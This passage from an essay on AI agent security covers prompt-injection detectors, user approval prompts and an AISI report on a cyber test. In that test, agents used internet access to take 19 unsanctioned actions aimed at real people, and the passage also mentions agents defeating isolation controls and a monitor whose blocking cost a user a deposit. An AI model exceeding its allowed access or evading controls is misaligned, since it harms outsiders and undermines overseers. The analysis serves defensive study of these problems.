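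The second test is better evidence because it used more than 10,000 runs of AgentDojo, an existing benchmark, and based the correct answers on what had changed in the simulated environment. The raw configuration scored 0.897, and a detector without any context scored 0.843. The profile's advantage over AlignmentCheck is 0.04, and about one pair in 20 is still ranked in the wrong order. AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a company would get at a particular setting, and that number matters as much here as in fraud scoring. The detector also runs after the agent has acted, which is too late to stop an email from being sent.

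These results answer part of Bhatia and Neuman's argument. An estimate can be much better than chance, and it improves with more information about an agent's purpose. But the results don't provide the missing definition of what a user meant. The benchmarks avoid that problem by specifying the right answers in advance.

### Asking a person

The remaining option is to ask the user. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 59 papers and 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that the products mostly rely on people.

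| Method | Products using it, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| The user sets which folders, networks or tools the agent may access | 16 |
| The user approves individual actions | 15 |
| The user writes rules for the agent | 14 |
| The user labels data sources as trusted or untrusted | 0 |
| A model checks actions against the user's request | 0 |

Wang and colleagues regard the adoption figures as evidence that human participation is more reliable than a model's judgement. But companies may choose approval prompts because they are cheap to build or because they shift responsibility to the user. Wang and colleagues argue more convincingly that prompts such as "fix this bug" leave out information that no model can recover, and that an attacker who can mislead the agent may also mislead the model that judges it.

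The prompts also put a heavy burden on users. Wang and colleagues say that one coding task, such as reorganising a login module, can produce dozens of them. They compare this with web browsers, where they say users click through more than 90% of certain security warnings without reading them. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found lower rates in a study of over 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only 33% of Firefox's. Reviewing an agent's commands is a different task, so these rates cannot be applied directly to agents. The gap between the two browsers suggests that people's attention depends partly on how the warning is designed.

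Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times in an afternoon and one of those actions is harmful. A developer who reads one prompt in ten, chosen at random, has a 10% chance of reading the harmful one. If four of the actions were irreversible and the system asked for approval only for those, the developer might read all four prompts, but would see the harmful action only if it was one of them.

Many products instead offer an "always allow" button. This reduces interruptions, but each click widens the agent's permissions, and Wang and colleagues found no principled way to narrow them again.

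Asking a question before the work starts can be more useful than requesting approval during it. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which agents that could ask users to clarify incomplete requests succeeded up to 74% more often than agents that couldn't. In Maria's case, asking "When do you need to arrive?" would have been enough. An approval prompt for a €60 ticket might not have been enough unless it showed the arrival time.

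The camera purchase shows that approval also depends on what the person sees. The enforcement layer should display the exact action from its own records and label the agent's explanation as coming from the agent. Otherwise, the agent controls both the request and the evidence the person uses to judge it.

Refusing without asking can harm the user too. Bhatia and Neuman imagine an agent that pays a deposit on a rental flat and then has to send the application documents. The letting agency's agent demands a full bank history and biometric identification, which exceeds what the user has permitted, so a security monitor stops the process. The monitor has protected the user's data, but the user loses the deposit without a chance to negotiate or accept the demand. Bhatia and Neuman suggest attaching a recovery step to the original permission, so that before the system takes the first action, it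 has a plan for undoing it. If the agency won't return deposits, the user's agent could ask, before paying, which documents the agency requires.

### Access wider than authority

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge in one of its tests had used the access they had been given for things nobody had authorised. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions, directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs across seven models.

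| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The agents stayed inside their sandbox, which kept them away from AISI's other systems. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools. It hadn't intended them to contact outsiders, but the network controls permitted it, and nobody had told the agents not to.

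In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls this an authority failure and contrasts it with another evaluation in July, in which OpenAI agents defeated isolation controls. The two problems need different repairs, since a stronger sandbox wouldn't have stopped AISI's agents from using a connection that the sandbox was supposed to allow.

AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm. The most serious attempt failed because a person outside the institute reviewed what an agent had submitted and refused it, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports. The reviewer had no connection with the test and no reason to accept the agent's account of its actions. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

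The rate of 10 in 122, or about 8%, doesn't predict how often agents will do this elsewhere. AISI had switched off the models' usual filters against cyber misuse, and an error in some runs made the task seem impossible by the intended route. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity, and the runs weren't fully independent. AISI also can't tell how well the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

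AISI had no system for watching this test as it ran, but its general security monitoring detected the activity from unusual network traffic. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope, and will require staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. If agents need the internet only to download tools, a network rule can allow downloads from a list of approved sites and block everything else. Such a rule doesn't depend on inferring what an agent intends, but it will make some tests less realistic.
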